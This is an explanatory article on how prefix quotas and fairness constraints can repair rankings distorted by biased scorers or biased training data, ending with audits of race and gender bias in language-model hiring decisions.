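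The proof works down the list one position at a time. Suppose the two rankings have the same pattern of groups so far. If the ideal ranking has someone from group B in the next position, the minimum goes up by one, and the ranker has to choose from group B. If the ideal ranking has someone from group A, that person is at least as good as anyone left in group B. The scorer has lowered group B's scores, so the group A applicant also has the higher score, and the ranker chooses from group A. The two rankings therefore have the same pattern of groups throughout. Within each group, the scores are in the right order, so the same people fill the same positions, apart from swaps between people of equal utility.

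The drawback is that the employer needs the ideal ranking to write down the table, and an employer who had that ranking would not need a quota. Celis and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, no single table works for every set of utilities. Suppose the members of group B in the example were worth 5, 4, 2 and 1, with group A unchanged. The best four candidates would then be 10, 8, 6 and 5, and their ranking would be worth 20.2. The quota of one half would produce 10, 5, 8, 4, worth 18.9, which is less than the 19.3 from the biased scores alone.

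### Why the share of the pool is a natural quota

An employer who sets a quota in advance has to assume something about the applicants. Celis and colleagues assume, as Kleinberg and Raghavan do, that every applicant's latent utility is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Under this assumption, the pattern of groups in the ideal ranking is pure chance. One can sort all the utilities first and only then decide at random which of them belong to group B, like painting some of the balls in a row blue without looking at their numbers. If group B makes up a share q\* of the pool, the ideal ranking has on average q\*k of its members in the first k positions, for every k up to the size of the smaller group. In terms of the size ratio α,

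q\* = α/(1 + α)

If the two groups are the same size, q\* is a half. If group B is a quarter the size of group A, q\* is a fifth. In a large pool, group B's members then appear on average at about positions 5, 10, 15 and so on.

The shape of the distribution does not affect q\*, as long as the distribution is continuous. The tail parameter δ changed every threshold for a single reserved place, but it has no effect on q\* because it changes how far apart applicants are, not their order.

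An average is a good guide only if the actual number stays close to it, which depends on the length of the list. With two places and equal groups in a large pool, the ideal shortlist has one member of group B on average, but about a quarter of the time it has none. A quota of one half then forces a swap that makes the shortlist worse. With 400 places and 1,000 applicants in each group, the average is 200 and the standard deviation is about 9. Celis and colleagues show that, for any δ′ of at least 2, the chance that the number falls short of its average by δ′ or more is at most e<sup>−2(δ′² − 1)/k</sup>. For 400 places and a shortfall of 40, this bound is less than one in 2,000.

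### What a proportional quota recovers

Celis and colleagues prove their strongest result for utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any β above 1, a prefix quota of q\* then gives a ranking whose expected value is close to the best possible. The gap shrinks as the ranking gets longer. With logarithmic weights, their bound on the gap, as a share of the best possible value, falls roughly as 1/√k for a ranking of k positions.

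The result requires that the ranking be no longer than the smaller group and that the weights fall gradually. Each step down must be no bigger than the one before, and the total drop must be small compared with the sum of all the weights. Logarithmic weights meet these requirements, but weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because the first position counts for so much that one mistake there causes a large loss even in a long list.

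For a shortlist, where every place has the same weight, they give explicit formulas. Take n applicants from group A, αn from group B and k places. With the quota, the list is worth about

k × [1 − k/(2(1 + α)n)]

Without the quota, if the bias is strong enough to shut out group B altogether, the list is worth about

k × [1 − k/(2n)]

With 1,000 applicants in each group, 400 places and β = 2, nobody in group B can score above 0.5, while about 500 members of group A do. Without a quota, all 400 places go to members of group A, whose true values are between 0.6 and 1, and the list's total value is about 320. The quota gives each group 200 places, which go to applicants with true values between 0.8 and 1, and the total rises to about 360. The best possible list is worth about 0.1 more, so the recovered share is over 99%.

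A smaller bias leaves less to recover. The values below come from the same approximations:

| β | Places for group B without a quota | Value without a quota | Value with q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 162 | 359 | 360 |
| 1.25 | 111 | 352 | 360 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 334 | 360 |
| 2 | 0 | 320 | 360 |
| 10 | 0 | 320 | 360 |

Above β = 5/3, group B has no places left, so the damage stops growing. The last column doesn't change because the quota gives group B 200 places in every case, and the scores only determine which 200 of its members get them.

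The quota q can also improve the list without being exactly right. With β = 2, a quota of either 25% or 75% would raise the value of the list from 320 to about 350, even though each is 25 percentage points away from the best quota of 50%. When the bias is mild, a narrower range of quotas helps. With β = 1.25, group B already gets 28% of the places without a quota, so a quota below 28% changes nothing, and one above about 72% makes the list worse than having no quota.

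These results are much more favourable to quotas than the thresholds for a single reserved place, mostly because the lists are longer. On a two-place shortlist with equal groups, a prefix quota of one half, rounded down, is the basic Rooney Rule, so for a power law with δ = 1 it still lowers expected quality whenever β is below about 1.85. But for 400 places and 1,000 applicants per group, with the same power law and β = 2, the list is worth about 1,700 without a quota and 1,790 with one, which again is nearly the best possible. Celis and colleagues have no proof for unbounded distributions like this one. In their argument for even spreads they ignore unlikely events, but with a heavy tail an unlikely event, such as missing the one outstanding applicant, can greatly reduce the list's value.

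For evenly spread utilities, their theorem also shows how well a rule works when it reserves several places instead of one, a question Kleinberg and Raghavan had left open.

### Exam scores and citations

Celis and colleagues also tested the quotas on two real distributions. The first was the scores of 384,977 candidates, about a quarter of them women, in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most selective engineering schools. They treated the scores as latent utilities, fitted separate curves to the men's and women's scores, and drew pools of 1,000 simulated applicants from those curves. They then divided the women's scores by a β of 1, 2 or 4 and filled a ranking of 100 logarithmically weighted positions. They set the share of women in the pool to a half, a third or a quarter, varied q from 0 to 0.5, and averaged 5,000 trials for each setting.

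With the right q, the quota came close to the best possible value. It beat the ranking without a quota over a wide range of q, and it generally helped as long as q was no higher than the women's share of the pool. The gains were largest near that share. When there was no bias, the quota lowered the value only slightly unless it was very strict.

The two curves were not identical. Men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2, and the men's scores were more spread out. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi's theorems assume a common distribution, so it is encouraging that the quota still worked when the assumption held only roughly. (They used the same exam data to simulate a scheme of extra seats for women, which raises the question of what to do when the scores themselves understate ability.)

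The second test used citations from Semantic Scholar, a database of about 47 million papers. Celis and colleagues guessed each author's gender from the first name and dropped those with ambiguous names, which left 3.9 million women and 5.1 million men. Total citations have a much heavier tail than exam scores. The researchers repeated the simulation with the same pool sizes and biases, but gave all 100 positions equal weight, and found much the same pattern. This result is their best evidence that proportional quotas work outside the bounded case.

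Both simulations add artificial bias by dividing every woman's score by the same number, which keeps the women in the correct order relative to one another. They show that the quota still works with realistic distributions of talent, but not what happens when a scorer also puts the women in the wrong order.

### Quotas set by a statistical test

Even an ideal ranking will sometimes have three members of group A at the top by chance, and a proportional quota will break them up. An alternative is to change the ranking only when group B has so few places that chance is an unlikely explanation.

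Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, proposed a widely used method of this kind. The user picks a target share p, perhaps from a law such as Spain's requirement that women make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts. The method then compares the ranking with a list filled by tossing a coin that comes up "group B" with probability p. Each prefix must contain at least the smallest number of group B members for which the coin would produce that number or fewer more than 10% of the time. With p = 0.5, a ranking needs one member of group B in the first four positions, two in the first seven, three in the first nine and four in the first twelve. A prefix quota of one half would require two, three, four and six in the same prefixes.

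Zehlike and colleagues applied the test to searches on XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for copywriters returned its first woman in seventh position. With p = 0.4, the test requires at least one woman in the first five positions, so this ranking fails. A search for economists returned a woman followed by nine men. This ranking fails at the ninth position, where the test requires a second woman.

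Testing every prefix gives a fair ranking many chances to fail, so its overall risk of failing is well above 10%. To lower that risk to 10% when p = 0.5, each test has to use a significance level of about 2% for a ranking of 100 positions and about 1% for one of 1,000. The original method of finding these levels did not work for very short rankings with a low p. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) replaced it with an exact calculation.

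The coin is also a slightly wrong model, because each pick from a real pool changes the odds for the next. If a pool of ten contains one member of group B, and the first five places have gone to other people, a random draw would pick her with probability 1/5, while the coin stays at 1/10. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the coin with random draws from the actual pool, without replacement, which follow the hypergeometric distribution. The two methods differ noticeably once the list takes up more than about a tenth of the pool. Draws from a finite pool vary less than coin tosses, so the new test is stricter.

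This version is closely related to the model of Celis and colleagues. If both groups' utilities come from the same distribution, the pattern of groups in the ideal ranking is a random draw without replacement. The hypergeometric test checks whether a ranking's pattern could plausibly have come from such a draw, while the prefix quota pushes the pattern towards the ideal ranking's average.

In a small pool, allowing for bad luck lowers the value of the ranking. In the eight-candidate example, the coin-toss test at the 10% level allows three members of group A before it requires someone from group B, which gives the order 10, 8, 6, 9, worth 21.9. Under the hypergeometric test, three in a row from group A has a probability of only 7%, so the first member of group B has to appear by third position. This gives the order 10, 8, 9, 6, worth 22.1. The coin-toss test recovers about 77% of the loss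 and the hypergeometric test about 83%, while the prefix quota recovers all of it.

The choice of rule hardly matters in a long list. With 400 places and equal groups, even a coin-toss test at the 1% level requires about 177 members of group B. If utilities are evenly spread and β = 2, a shortlist with that many has a utility of just over 359, compared with 360 under the full quota.

The two approaches also treat the scores differently. Zehlike and colleagues measure a ranking's quality by its scores, while acknowledging that these may be biased, so a quota can lower the measured quality but never raise it. They leave it to the user to judge whether the scores are unfair. A ranking can also fail the test when its scores are fair. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues examined a cohort of 56 university students ranked by grades, 58% of them from poorer families. A fair random process would produce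 a ranking this unfavourable to the poorer students only about 4% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the difference in grades may have been real.

### How many, and who

The proof that suitable minimums restore the ideal ranking doesn't depend on the size of the bias. It assumes only that the scorer marks group B down and keeps its members in the right order. Dividing by β meets both conditions, as would many other kinds of bias. If the scorer deducted seven points from everyone in group B in the example, their scores would be 2, 0, −2 and −5, and the quota of one half would still return 10, 9, 8, 7. The fixed handicap that Wennerås and Wold estimated for women in Sweden would therefore be no harder to correct than a proportional one. Celis and colleagues add that the quotas withstand open prejudice, since a reviewer who gives one group scores close to zero can't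 reduce its number of places.

The direction of the bias doesn't matter either if the quota fixes the exact number from each group in every prefix instead of only a minimum. Suppose the scorer tripled group B's utilities. The top four by score would have utilities of 9, 7, 5 and 10, a total of 31, and a minimum for group B would change nothing. If the rule instead required exactly 0, 1, 1 and 2 members of group B in the first one, two, three and four positions, the ranking would again be 10, 9, 8, 7. With exact numbers, the ranker never compares someone in group A with someone in group B, so the employer could rank the two groups separately and merge the lists, whether a language model scores the applications, compares them in pairs or orders them all in one prompt.

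So any order-preserving bias, whatever its size or form, is repairable if the employer has the right numbers. The loss that remains comes from two sources, which one can write as

total loss = (best possible value − best value with these group numbers) + (best value with these group numbers − actual value)

The first bracket is *between-group error*, the loss from having the wrong number of people from each group at some point in the list. The second is *within-group error*, the loss from choosing the wrong people from a group or putting them in the wrong order. In the eight-candidate example, all 7 points that the shortlist loses to bias are between-group error, since the four people on it are the best four in group A.

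A single measure of accuracy can hide this difference. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a system that recommends items to users. Suppose there are three items from each group and the user wants only one of the six.

- The system ranks them A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and the user wants A1.
- The system ranks them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, and the user wants B1.

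Either way, the wanted item is in fourth position and ranks above two of the other five, so the overall accuracy is 2/5. But A1 ranks below both other items in its group, while B1 ranks above both others in its group and below all of group A. A prefix quota of one half would move B1 up to second position, but it would move A1 down to fifth because it doesn't correct the order within group A.

Methods that aim to treat groups equally can make the ranking within each group less accurate. *Fair Pairs* (2024) tested ways of building a ranking from pairwise comparisons, and one fairness-aware method made the two groups' results more equal but had a higher error within groups.

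Later work by some of the same researchers shows how much quotas depend on good information about individuals. In *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias*, Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023) consider an employer that combines many biased rankings, perhaps from different reviewers, into one shortlist. If the employer counts only the first choice in each ranking, the number of rankings needed for a quota to give a nearly ideal shortlist grows exponentially with the number of candidates. If it awards points for every position, as in the Borda count, the number grows far more slowly. First choices reveal very little about who is second or third best in a group. The quota can't supply that information because it sets only how many people to take from the group, leaving the scores to determine which ones.

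## Scores learned from biased data

If bias divides every group B score by β, the group's members stay in the correct order. In practice, scoring software learns from records of earlier applicants, and whether it preserves that order depends on what is wrong with those records.

A typical record lists an applicant's features, such as degrees, skills and past jobs, with a label, such as "good hire" or "reject". Training looks for the rule that best predicts the labels from the features. If the records misrepresent group B, the rule will too, even if nobody who built the software is prejudiced.

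### How the records go wrong

Good candidates from group B may be missing from the data. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so the data include no successes from people who were rejected or never applied. Software that retrains on its own choices can widen this gap.

Other good candidates may have the wrong label, because a label is often just someone's opinion. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of a résumé scorer that is trained on a biased hiring manager's scores and then reproduces the manager's bias.

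Deleting names and group membership from the records solves neither problem, because other features can carry the same information. If most graduates of a certain college belong to group B, and past assessors underrated group B, then a scorer trained on their ratings learns to give that college's graduates lower scores.

Adding features can make a scorer worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) illustrate this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* with software that learns from arrests to predict crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the area has little effect on behaviour, including it as a feature improves predictions of arrests but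 worsens predictions of crime.

The same could happen in hiring with a college that managers look down on. Of two applicants with equal ratings from past managers, the one from that college probably had to be better to earn hers, but her next rating is likely to be lower than the other applicant's. Using the applicants' colleges therefore makes a scorer better at predicting ratings but worse at predicting quality.

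### When training rejects a whole group

Blum and Stangl modelled missing and mislabelled candidates. Each group has a best possible rule that sorts its applicants into those who look strong and those who look weak. The rule may use different features in each group. It is wrong about a fraction e of people, because features don't fully determine who is good. Both e and the share of people who look strong are the same in both groups. Group A's records are accurate. In group B, a good candidate stays in the records with probability s<sub>G</sub> and any other candidate with probability s<sub>N</sub>. Assessors then label each remaining good candidate as bad with probability v.

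Suppose there are 1,200 applicants in group A and 600 in group B, half of each group looks strong, and e is one third. Suppose also that three-quarters of the good candidates in group B are missing from the records, and that nothing else is wrong with the data.

| Group | Looks | Good | Not good | Good candidates left in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | strong | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| A | weak | 200 | 400 | 200 |
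| B | strong | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| B | weak | 100 | 200 | 25 |

The right rule accepts everyone who looks strong. But among the strong-looking members of group B, the records now contain only 50 good candidates and 100 bad ones. Rejecting all of group B produces 75 errors on the records, while the right rule produces 125, so training that minimizes errors rejects the whole group. On the original 600 people, the learned rule makes 300 errors, compared with 200 for the right rule. The switch is sudden, because training still produces the right rule as long as more than half of group B's good candidates remain in the records.

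Blum and Stangl propose training under *equal opportunity*, which requires the rule to accept the same share of good candidates from each group. The right rule meets this requirement even on the biased records, because the good candidates went missing at random and those who remain are typical. It accepts 400 of the 600 good candidates in group A and 50 of the remaining 75 in group B, which is two-thirds of each. A rule that rejected all of group B would also have to reject all of group A, which would add 200 errors and avoid only 50.

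If r is group B's share of the population and the data is unlimited, Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the right rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2v)s<sub>G</sub> − e s<sub>N</sub>] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)s<sub>N</sub> − e(1 − 2v)s<sub>G</sub>] > 0

The first condition ensures that the right rule makes fewer errors on the records than rejecting everyone, and the second that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. The term with (1 − r) comes from group A's accurate records, so the remedy works best when group B is small. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below a third, the remedy works however many good candidates are missing or mislabelled, provided a few remain. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) shows that the conditions are also necessary, and that they still suffice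 if e varies from person to person up to a fixed limit.

A simpler remedy is to give group B's good candidates extra weight until they make up the same share of the records as in group A. Blum and Stangl show that this works for missing good candidates alone or mislabelled ones alone, but can fail when the records have both faults. Suppose 100 of 400 applicants in group B are good, and the features identify them perfectly. The records leave out 200 of the other 300, and assessors label half of the good candidates as bad. The records then show 50 good candidates out of 200. That is the correct share, so reweighting changes nothing, and an employer that compared only the groups' overall success rates would find nothing wrong. But because half of the good candidates are labelled bad, the correct rule makes 50 errors on these records, the same number as rejecting the whole group, and training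 could produce either rule.

All of this assumes that the two groups contain the same share of good candidates. Blum and Stangl concede that this assumption may not be realistic in every setting. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly assume that both groups have the same distribution of latent utility.

### Equal selection rates

*Demographic parity* requires the rule to accept the same share of all applicants from each group, whether or not they are good. Blum and Stangl find that it fails when good candidates are missing from the records. In the example, the right rule accepts half of group A but only 150 of the 375 people left in group B's records, or 40%. A rule that equalizes these rates has to accept people from group B who look weak or reject people from group A who look strong.

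The failure comes from calculating the rates on incomplete records. Sharma and Deshpande calculate them over everyone who applied, and the right rule then accepts half of each group. Demographic parity can also recover the right rule in their version, but under narrower conditions. In the example, it works if more than a tenth of group B's good candidates remain in the records, while equal opportunity has no such limit. If the only fault is mislabelling, nobody is missing, so s<sub>G</sub> and s<sub>N</sub> are both 1 and the two remedies work under the same conditions. Blum and Stangl had expected demographic parity to do badly in this case as well.

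A prefix quota resembles demographic parity. If q is group B's share of the pool, the quota keeps the groups' selection rates roughly equal wherever the recruiter stops reading. Equal opportunity would not work as a rule for a live list, because nobody yet knows which applicants are good. The quota also avoids the main weakness Blum and Stangl found, because an employer counts current applicants rather than people in old records. It would reserve too many places if group B's best candidates were also missing from the applicant pool.

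Blum and Stangl were inspired by Kleinberg and Raghavan but noted that the Rooney Rule does not apply directly to training. An employer can still leave the biased scorer unchanged and apply the quota to its scores if the bias is order-preserving.

### What the bias does to the order

Take all the group B applicants with a particular set of features, and let η be the share of them who are good. This is the score that an accurate scorer would give them. In the biased records, the good ones who remain are in proportion to s<sub>G</sub>η and the others to s<sub>N</sub>(1 − η), and only a fraction 1 − v of the good ones have the right label. Dividing the correctly labelled good candidates by everyone who remains gives Sharma and Deshpande's formula for the share that the scorer learns:

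(1 − v)η / ((1 − c)η + c), where c = s<sub>N</sub>/s<sub>G</sub>

Here v is the chance that assessors label a good member of group B as bad, and c is how many times likelier an unsuitable member is to stay in the records than a good one. With v = 0.2 and c = 2, assessors mislabel one good candidate in five, and good candidates are half as likely as others to be in the records:

| True probability | Learned score | True probability divided by score |
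|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

If nobody is missing from the data, c is 1 and the formula reduces to (1 − v)η, which is the Kleinberg-Raghavan model with β = 1/(1 − v). For example, if assessors mislabel half of the good candidates in group B, the resulting scorer has a β of 2. When data is missing, the reduction is uneven, and the weakest candidates lose the largest share of their score.

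The scores are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result for equal groups and utilities with a ceiling therefore applies if group B's scores stay a fixed distance below 1. Mislabelling guarantees this gap, because it limits group B's scores to at most 1 − v. Missing data alone doesn't guarantee it, because a candidate who is certain to be good still scores 1.

For any v below 1 and any positive c, the learned score rises with η, so the two faults in the data produce an order-preserving bias, as Sharma and Deshpande prove. If the bias also lowers group B's scores, the ranking theorem of Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi applies. A quota can then repair a scorer that learned from records with missing and mislabelled candidates, without anyone estimating v or c. This is an inference from two theorems, one about classifiers and the other about rankings.

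The inference needs some qualifications. The formula lowers every score in group B only if c is at least 1 − v. If the candidates missing from the records are mainly unsuitable ones, weaker members of group B can score too high, and the employer needs to select an exact number from each group instead of a minimum. The "ideal" ranking is also only the best that the features allow.

The theorems also assume enough data to learn every score exactly. Mislabelling moves scores closer together, which makes applicants harder to tell apart. Suppose one type of applicant is good 80% of the time and another 60%. If assessors mislabel half of the good ones, the scorer has to distinguish 40% from 30%, which takes about 4.5 times as many records as distinguishing 80% from 60% with the same reliability. Group B often has fewer records to begin with. With too few, random error will put some of its members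 in the wrong order even if the bias would not.

### Hiding the group can scramble it

The formula describes a scorer that learns about group B separately. Many employers remove group membership from the data, so the scorer learns from both groups together. Each applicant's score is then an average of group A's accurate rate and group B's biased rate, weighted by how many people with the applicant's features belong to each group.

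Suppose two applicants from group B have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, features mean the same thing in both groups, and v and c are 0.2 and 2 as before. In the records, 90% of the people with the first applicant's profile belong to group B, so her score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.53, or 0.56. Only 10% of the people with the second applicant's profile do, so his score is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.43, or 0.67. The better candidate ranks lower because her résumé is more typical of group B. A scorer given each applicant's group would have ranked her first.

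A reserved place would then tend to go to the members of group B who most resemble group A. If features do mean the same thing in both groups, it would be better for the employer to avoid the biased records by training the scorer on group A's records alone, an option Blum and Stangl point out.

### When assessors discount only some candidates

Blum and Stangl's model also assumes that assessors are equally likely to mislabel any good member of group B. Real employers may instead object to particular features. For *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, Oreopoulos (2009) sent 6,000 invented résumés to employers in Toronto. Applicants with English names and Canadian education and experience received interview requests 16% of the time, compared with 5% for applicants with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names and foreign education and experience. Replacing the foreign experience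 with Canadian experience raised the 5% rate to 11%. Among applicants with four to six years of Canadian experience, having a Canadian degree as well made no difference.

So employers discounted foreign names somewhat and foreign experience heavily, but not foreign degrees once applicants had local experience. A later version with 13,000 résumés, *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?* (Oreopoulos, 2011), found that listing a highly selective university or a multinational employer did not reduce the discount. Some of the discount may be accurate, since work in Mumbai may predict performance in Toronto less well than local work does. If part of it is inaccurate, a scorer that learned from these decisions would rank some immigrants below less able applicants.

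The eight-candidate example shows how this affects a quota. Suppose each utility is the person's chance, out of ten, of doing the job well. Suppose also that only the applicant with utility 9 gained her experience abroad, and that assessors labelled half of the good candidates who had foreign experience as bad but treated everyone else fairly.

| Group B applicant | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|
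| 9 | abroad | 4.5 |
| 7 | local | 7 |
| 5 | local | 5 |
| 2 | local | 2 |

Without a quota, the shortlisted applicants are worth 10, 8, 7 and 6, a total of 31 out of a possible 34. A prefix quota of one half selects the two applicants in group B with the highest scores, who are worth 7 and 5, and the total falls to 30. The quota corrects the number chosen from each group, which removes the between-group error of 1. But the within-group error rises from 2 to 4, because the second place for group B goes to the wrong person.

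The result depends on the size of the discount. If assessors had mislabelled fewer than 44% of the good candidates with foreign experience, the applicant worth 9 would still have ranked second in group B, and the quota would have recovered the full 34. The employer could also reach 34 by reserving a place for applicants with foreign experience instead of for group B, which would replace the applicant worth 6 with the one worth 9. This works because the discount is the same for everyone in the narrower group, but the employer has to know which feature the assessors held against people.

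Human assessors can also rank weaker candidates above stronger ones. Ohio State University's *High GPA could work against young women job hunters* (2018) describes an experiment in which the sociologist Natasha Quadlin sent out 2,106 applications from invented graduates. Women with higher grades received fewer callbacks, while men's grades made little difference overall. The pattern was strongest in mathematics. According to Salon's *Are smart women scary?* (2018), about 15% of both men and women with a B average in mathematics got callbacks. For mathematics graduates who averaged an A, the callback rate was nearly 25% for men and under 10% for women. If grades reflect ability, a scorer that learned from these callbacks would rank weaker women above stronger ones, and a place reserved for women would go to a weaker candidate.

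Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out the theory of errors that depend on features. If assessors label a good candidate as bad with probability v(x) and a bad one as good with probability w(x), where x stands for the candidate's features, then the share the scorer learns is

(1 − v(x))η(x) + w(x)(1 − η(x))

This does not always rise with η. Menon and colleagues prove that the order stays the same if the error rates depend on a candidate's features only through the candidate's quality, errors are most common among borderline candidates, and v − w never increases as candidates get better. The Toronto employers broke the first condition if they discounted a place of work for reasons unrelated to quality. Quadlin's employers, by contrast, marked women down more as their grades improved.

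Labeling errors affect yes-or-no decisions less than rankings. Menon and colleagues show that if assessors are equally likely to mislabel good and bad candidates with the same features, and do so less than half the time, every candidate's score stays on the correct side of 50%. But a candidate with a 0.9 probability of being good and a 40% error rate gets a score of 0.58, while one with a 0.7 probability and no errors keeps a score of 0.7. The weaker candidate therefore ranks higher, even though both scores are correctly above 50%. A scorer can do well on a test of accept-or-reject decisions and still give a reserved place to the wrong person.

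### From hiring records to language models

These models of bias apply fairly directly if an employer fine-tunes a language model on its own past decisions. But most language models are not trained on any particular employer's records. Developers first train a *base model* to predict general text. They then *post-train* it, usually by training it to imitate good answers and then rewarding answers that people prefer. No stage uses a label for "good hire", so v and c have no obvious values.

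Preference ratings are the closest thing to labels in language model training. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that adds "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the same answer and compares the scores. Any difference could pass into the language model. Fair ratings would not guarantee a fair reward model, though. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models trained on the same preference data but built from different base models inherited different values.

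Two studies have traced hiring bias by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found that base models showed small demographic effects but barely responded to qualifications. In ten matched pairs, post-training more than tripled the weight on every qualification. It also increased the models' preference for women and Black candidates and their penalty for disabled ones. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found that post-training in ten other pairs made models better at choosing on job-relevant traits but 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, both changes came mainly from the stage at which the model is trained to imitate example answers.

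Post-training creates most of a language model's ability to rank candidates and, at the same time, much of its bias. This differs from Blum and Stangl's account, in which biased data distorts an existing accurate order, because a base model has hardly any order to distort.

A scorer trained on records of past discrimination is likely to give lower scores to the groups that suffered it, but post-training can have the opposite effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that developers may overcorrect when they train models to avoid harming disadvantaged groups, and notes that a clean test would compare matched base and post-trained models. Wang and colleagues' model pairs come close to such a test, and their results for race and gender are consistent with overcorrection. Their result for disability is not, although they found that Olmo 3's safety training data contained less material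 about the treatment of disabled people than about gender or race.

Post-training leaves some of what the base model learned in place. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined the gender that models gave characters in stories when the prompt left it open. After three successive stages of post-training, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.3, 2.8 and 3.1 times those in the base model. But the models kept the base model's stereotypes about which jobs women do. If hiring scores behave the same way, one part of the bias would be a general shift, which a quota can handle, and another would vary with the job.

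Wang and colleagues also found that the bias depends on an applicant's features. Post-trained models gave all three groups more credit for general skills than otherwise identical applicants outside those groups received. Women and Black candidates also got extra credit for work experience, but disabled candidates did not. All three groups received an additional penalty if their application listed no experience. A model might therefore rank the more skilled of two disabled applicants above the more experienced one, but reverse the order if neither had a disability. If disability doesn't change how much skills and experience matter to the job, at least one of those orders must be wrong. If the order for the disabled applicants is wrong, a place reserved for disabled applicants goes to the weaker candidate.

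## Which groups language models mark down, and by how much

A quota helps only if it reserves places for the group that the scorer underrates, and on a short list the markdown must also be large. Name-swap audits measure which groups a particular model marks down and by how much. Most audits of recent models find either no gap by race or gender, or a small one in favour of Black and female names. These models therefore often do not mark down the groups that Rooney Rules usually protect.

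### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used the design of an earlier field experiment, with a language model in place of the employers. In that experiment, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Applications with White-sounding names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names.

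Researchers took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

In most pairs, both applicants got the same answer, so the gap comes from the few pairs where the answers differed. GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from May 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. The White applicant got the "yes" in 953 of them and the Black applicant in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives White names an advantage of 2.12 percentage points.

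For gender, Gao and colleagues ran 48,048 pairs through 13 of the models. In the table, a positive number means the model favoured White or male applicants, and brackets mark gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
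| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. Three of the smallest gaps (by race for Gemini and Grok, and by gender for Gemma) are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

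Other work also finds that models favor women. The 2026 results of *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, pooled across several models, some of them old, show women 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the bias and then, as the techniques matured, moved models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 on race. Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased the preference for women and Black candidates, which is also consistent with the reversal. The move towards neutrality is less certain, because GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The audit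 included only one model from 2023, so we can't tell from it how common the older direction of bias was.

A yes-or-no answer also hides any markdown too small to push an applicant below the model's cutoff. The cutoffs varied widely: in the race test, GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of applicants and GPT-oss-120b passed 13%. When a model passes nine in ten applicants, its answers are little help in predicting which two it would rank highest. GPT-oss-120b passed 45% of applicants in the gender test, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why that rate differs from its rate in the race test.

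All the jobs were entry-level, and the model received only the firm, job title, location and date of the advert, with no description of the work. Gao and colleagues also switched off the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before they answer, though an employer might leave it on.

### Ratings, rankings and reasoning

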